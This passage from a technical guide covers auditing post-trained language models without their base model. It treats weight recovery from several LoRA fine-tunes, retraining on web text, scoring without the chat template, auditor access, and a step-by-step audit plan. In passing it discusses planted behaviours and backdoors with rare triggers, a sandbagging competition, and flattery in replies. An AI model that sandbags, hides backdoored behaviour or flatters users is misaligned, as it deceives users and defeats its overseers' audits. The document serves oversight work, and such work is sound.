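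A single fine-tune isn't enough to recover the parent model, because the method could return that fine-tune unchanged and fit perfectly. Two fine-tunes still leave many possible parents. In tests on Mistral-7B, Horwitz and colleagues reduced the typical squared error in a weight to about 10⁻¹⁶ using 12 supervised fine-tunes, and to about 10⁻²² using 8 DPO fine-tunes. The generated text also became much closer to the parent's, although with the supervised fine-tunes the similarity varied a lot between repetitions. The error figures average the layers on a logarithmic scale, so they can hide a few layers that the method recovered badly.

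An auditor without the base model can't directly measure the error in the rebuilt parent weights W, but can measure how well W plus a low-rank update Mᵢ fits each fine-tune. In the experiments, this fit had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error. The auditor could also rebuild the parent from two different groups of fine-tunes and compare the results layer by layer. The difference between two LoRA fine-tunes of one parent has low rank, so checking the rank helps to confirm that models share a parent. A fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 stood out clearly on this check among fine-tunes of version 1.5.

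The method recovers the last model that the fine-tunes have in common. If ten companies applied LoRA to a public chat model, the auditor would recover the chat model, not the pretrained base model. Horwitz and colleagues leave open the harder case in which developers update all the weights.

### Retraining on web text

OpenAI released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss-20b, and the researcher Jack Morris tried to turn it back into a base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base model* quotes his claim that the result again "just predicts the next token on generic text". According to the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, he trained it for 1,500 steps, with 16 texts from the FineWeb corpus per step, using LoRA on three layers. This changed about 60 million parameters, or 0.3 per cent of the total.

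Retraining made the model write ordinary text, as a base model does, instead of reasoning through an answer, but there is little reason to think that it restored the original probabilities. Even if each of the 24,000 texts were 4,096 tokens long, they would total only 98 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. Such brief training can't remove each fact and habit that post-training added.

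This makes the retrained model a misleading reference. The log-ratio measures how retraining on web text changed the post-trained model, so if a planted behaviour survives the retraining, both models show it and the log-ratio is near zero. The retrained model may still help find suppressed knowledge, because even fine-tuning on ordinary chats made Casademunt and colleagues' censored models more truthful.

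Researchers could use Olmo 3 to measure how much such retraining recovers. They would retrain the final model on web text and compare it with the real base model:

share recovered = 1 − KL(base ‖ rebuilt) / KL(base ‖ post)

If the original distance is 40 nats and the rebuilt model is still 10 nats away, retraining has removed 75 per cent of the distance. Researchers should measure this percentage separately on web text and on the behaviours that matter to an audit. Retraining could remove nearly all of the distance on web text, because the model has learned to write web pages again, but almost none on flattery or political questions.

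### Leaving out the chat template

The easiest check is to give the post-trained model plain text without its chat template. The model often continues the text as a base model would. In Brzozowski and colleagues' tests, prompting this way revealed much of the content implanted in Gemma-3-1B, without any amplification.

The same result shows that leaving out the template doesn't return the model to its earlier state, since the implanted facts remain. Scoring one model with and without the template therefore can't replace a comparison with the base model. To find out how close a post-trained model without its template is to the base model in a given family, the auditor can take a related model whose base is public and score the same plain text under its base and post-trained versions.

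### Who has access to what

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that open-weight developers often publish a base model with the assistant. Its example is Ministral 3 3B, for which it uses a base model that a third party converted to 8-bit format. The developer's original files are a better choice for measuring small log-ratios. Not every size in a model family has a public base model. Qwen3 has one at 8 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. Meta and Google have released base models for the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 assistants discussed earlier. Olmo 3 remains the fullest release and includes intermediate checkpoints.

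Commercial interfaces vary in what they return, and companies can change them at any time. Luo and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o because they needed probabilities only for a few answer letters. To score a prepared statement, however, an auditor needs an interface that returns the probability of every token in the supplied text, including unlikely ones.

When an interface lists only the most likely tokens, an auditor can detect some drops in the probability of unlisted tokens, but not rises. Suppose the interface lists five tokens and the fifth has a probability of 0.002. Any unlisted token then has a probability of at most 0.002. If the reference model gives an unlisted token 0.05, the log-ratio is at most log(0.002 / 0.05), or −3.2 nats, so the audited model gives that token a much lower probability than the reference model does.

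Without any probabilities, the auditor can only sample answers and count how often each one appears. These counts roughly estimate the probabilities of common short answers, but a particular 50-word sentence may never appear in the samples. Some companies also offer fine-tuning through an interface, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* suggests they could adapt it for limited-parameter tests without sharing the weights.

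Outside evaluators depend on what the developer agrees to provide. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging competition, the auditors could eventually train the models but not compare them with the originals. In Egler and colleagues' study, the auditor works on behalf of the company that runs the fine-tuning service and sees the data and both models. An independent evaluator of a commercial assistant cannot assume either kind of access.

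A developer that won't release the base model could still score texts for the auditor and return the log-likelihood of each token. The auditor should mix control texts with the texts of interest so that the developer can't easily tell which scores matter. If the auditor can compute some of the post-trained model's scores independently, it should also request those scores through the same channel and compare the two sets. This would detect formatting mistakes, but a determined developer could still return false scores for the base model.

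### A copied model without its ancestors

Someone who holds a leaked or stolen copy of a post-trained model has the weights but usually no base model, checkpoints or training data. They can read its activations, fine-tune it and sample raw text from it, so they have more tools than a customer of the commercial service. But they can't measure its distance from its base model, recover its implicit reward or tell which behaviours pretraining produced. Spectral DeTuning needs several LoRA fine-tunes of the same model, so it can't recover the base model from a single copy. Applying it to later LoRA fine-tunes of the copy would only recover the copy itself.

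The holder also has to consider whether someone altered the model after copying it. To check, the holder can compare the copy with the developer's public service, because an unaltered copy should give nearly the same probabilities on the same input. A hidden system prompt, a newer version or different numerical precision could also cause a mismatch. Agreement on ordinary prompts wouldn't rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger. This check is based on reasoning and hasn't been tested.

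### An order of work without the base model

1. Search for any ancestor: a base model under an older name, an intermediate checkpoint or the previous release. If several LoRA fine-tunes of the same parent exist, try to recover the parent's weights.
2. Ask the developer to score a set of texts under the base model. If it refuses, ask for the post-training data.
3. Run the checks that need no reference. Measure confidence on questions with known answers, ask about the same facts in different contexts, and sample raw text and user messages without the chat template.
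4. Compare the model with its previous release or a similar public model. Treat any difference as a lead, because it may come from pretraining.
5. Check important facts and confidence estimates against base models from at least two other developers. If they disagree with each other, neither is a reliable guide to the missing one.
6. For each suspected behaviour, write a few hundred examples and run limited-parameter fine-tuning, with control behaviours and an unrelated control model.
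7. If the interface returns next-token scores, decode against several safety-prompted references and look for the same content in normal samples.
8. Confirm each finding on the unmodified model and report how often it occurs, on which prompts.
9. State separately which questions need the exact base model. If 40 of 50 replies flatter the user, the auditor can report that rate but should leave open whether pretraining or post-training produced the flattery.
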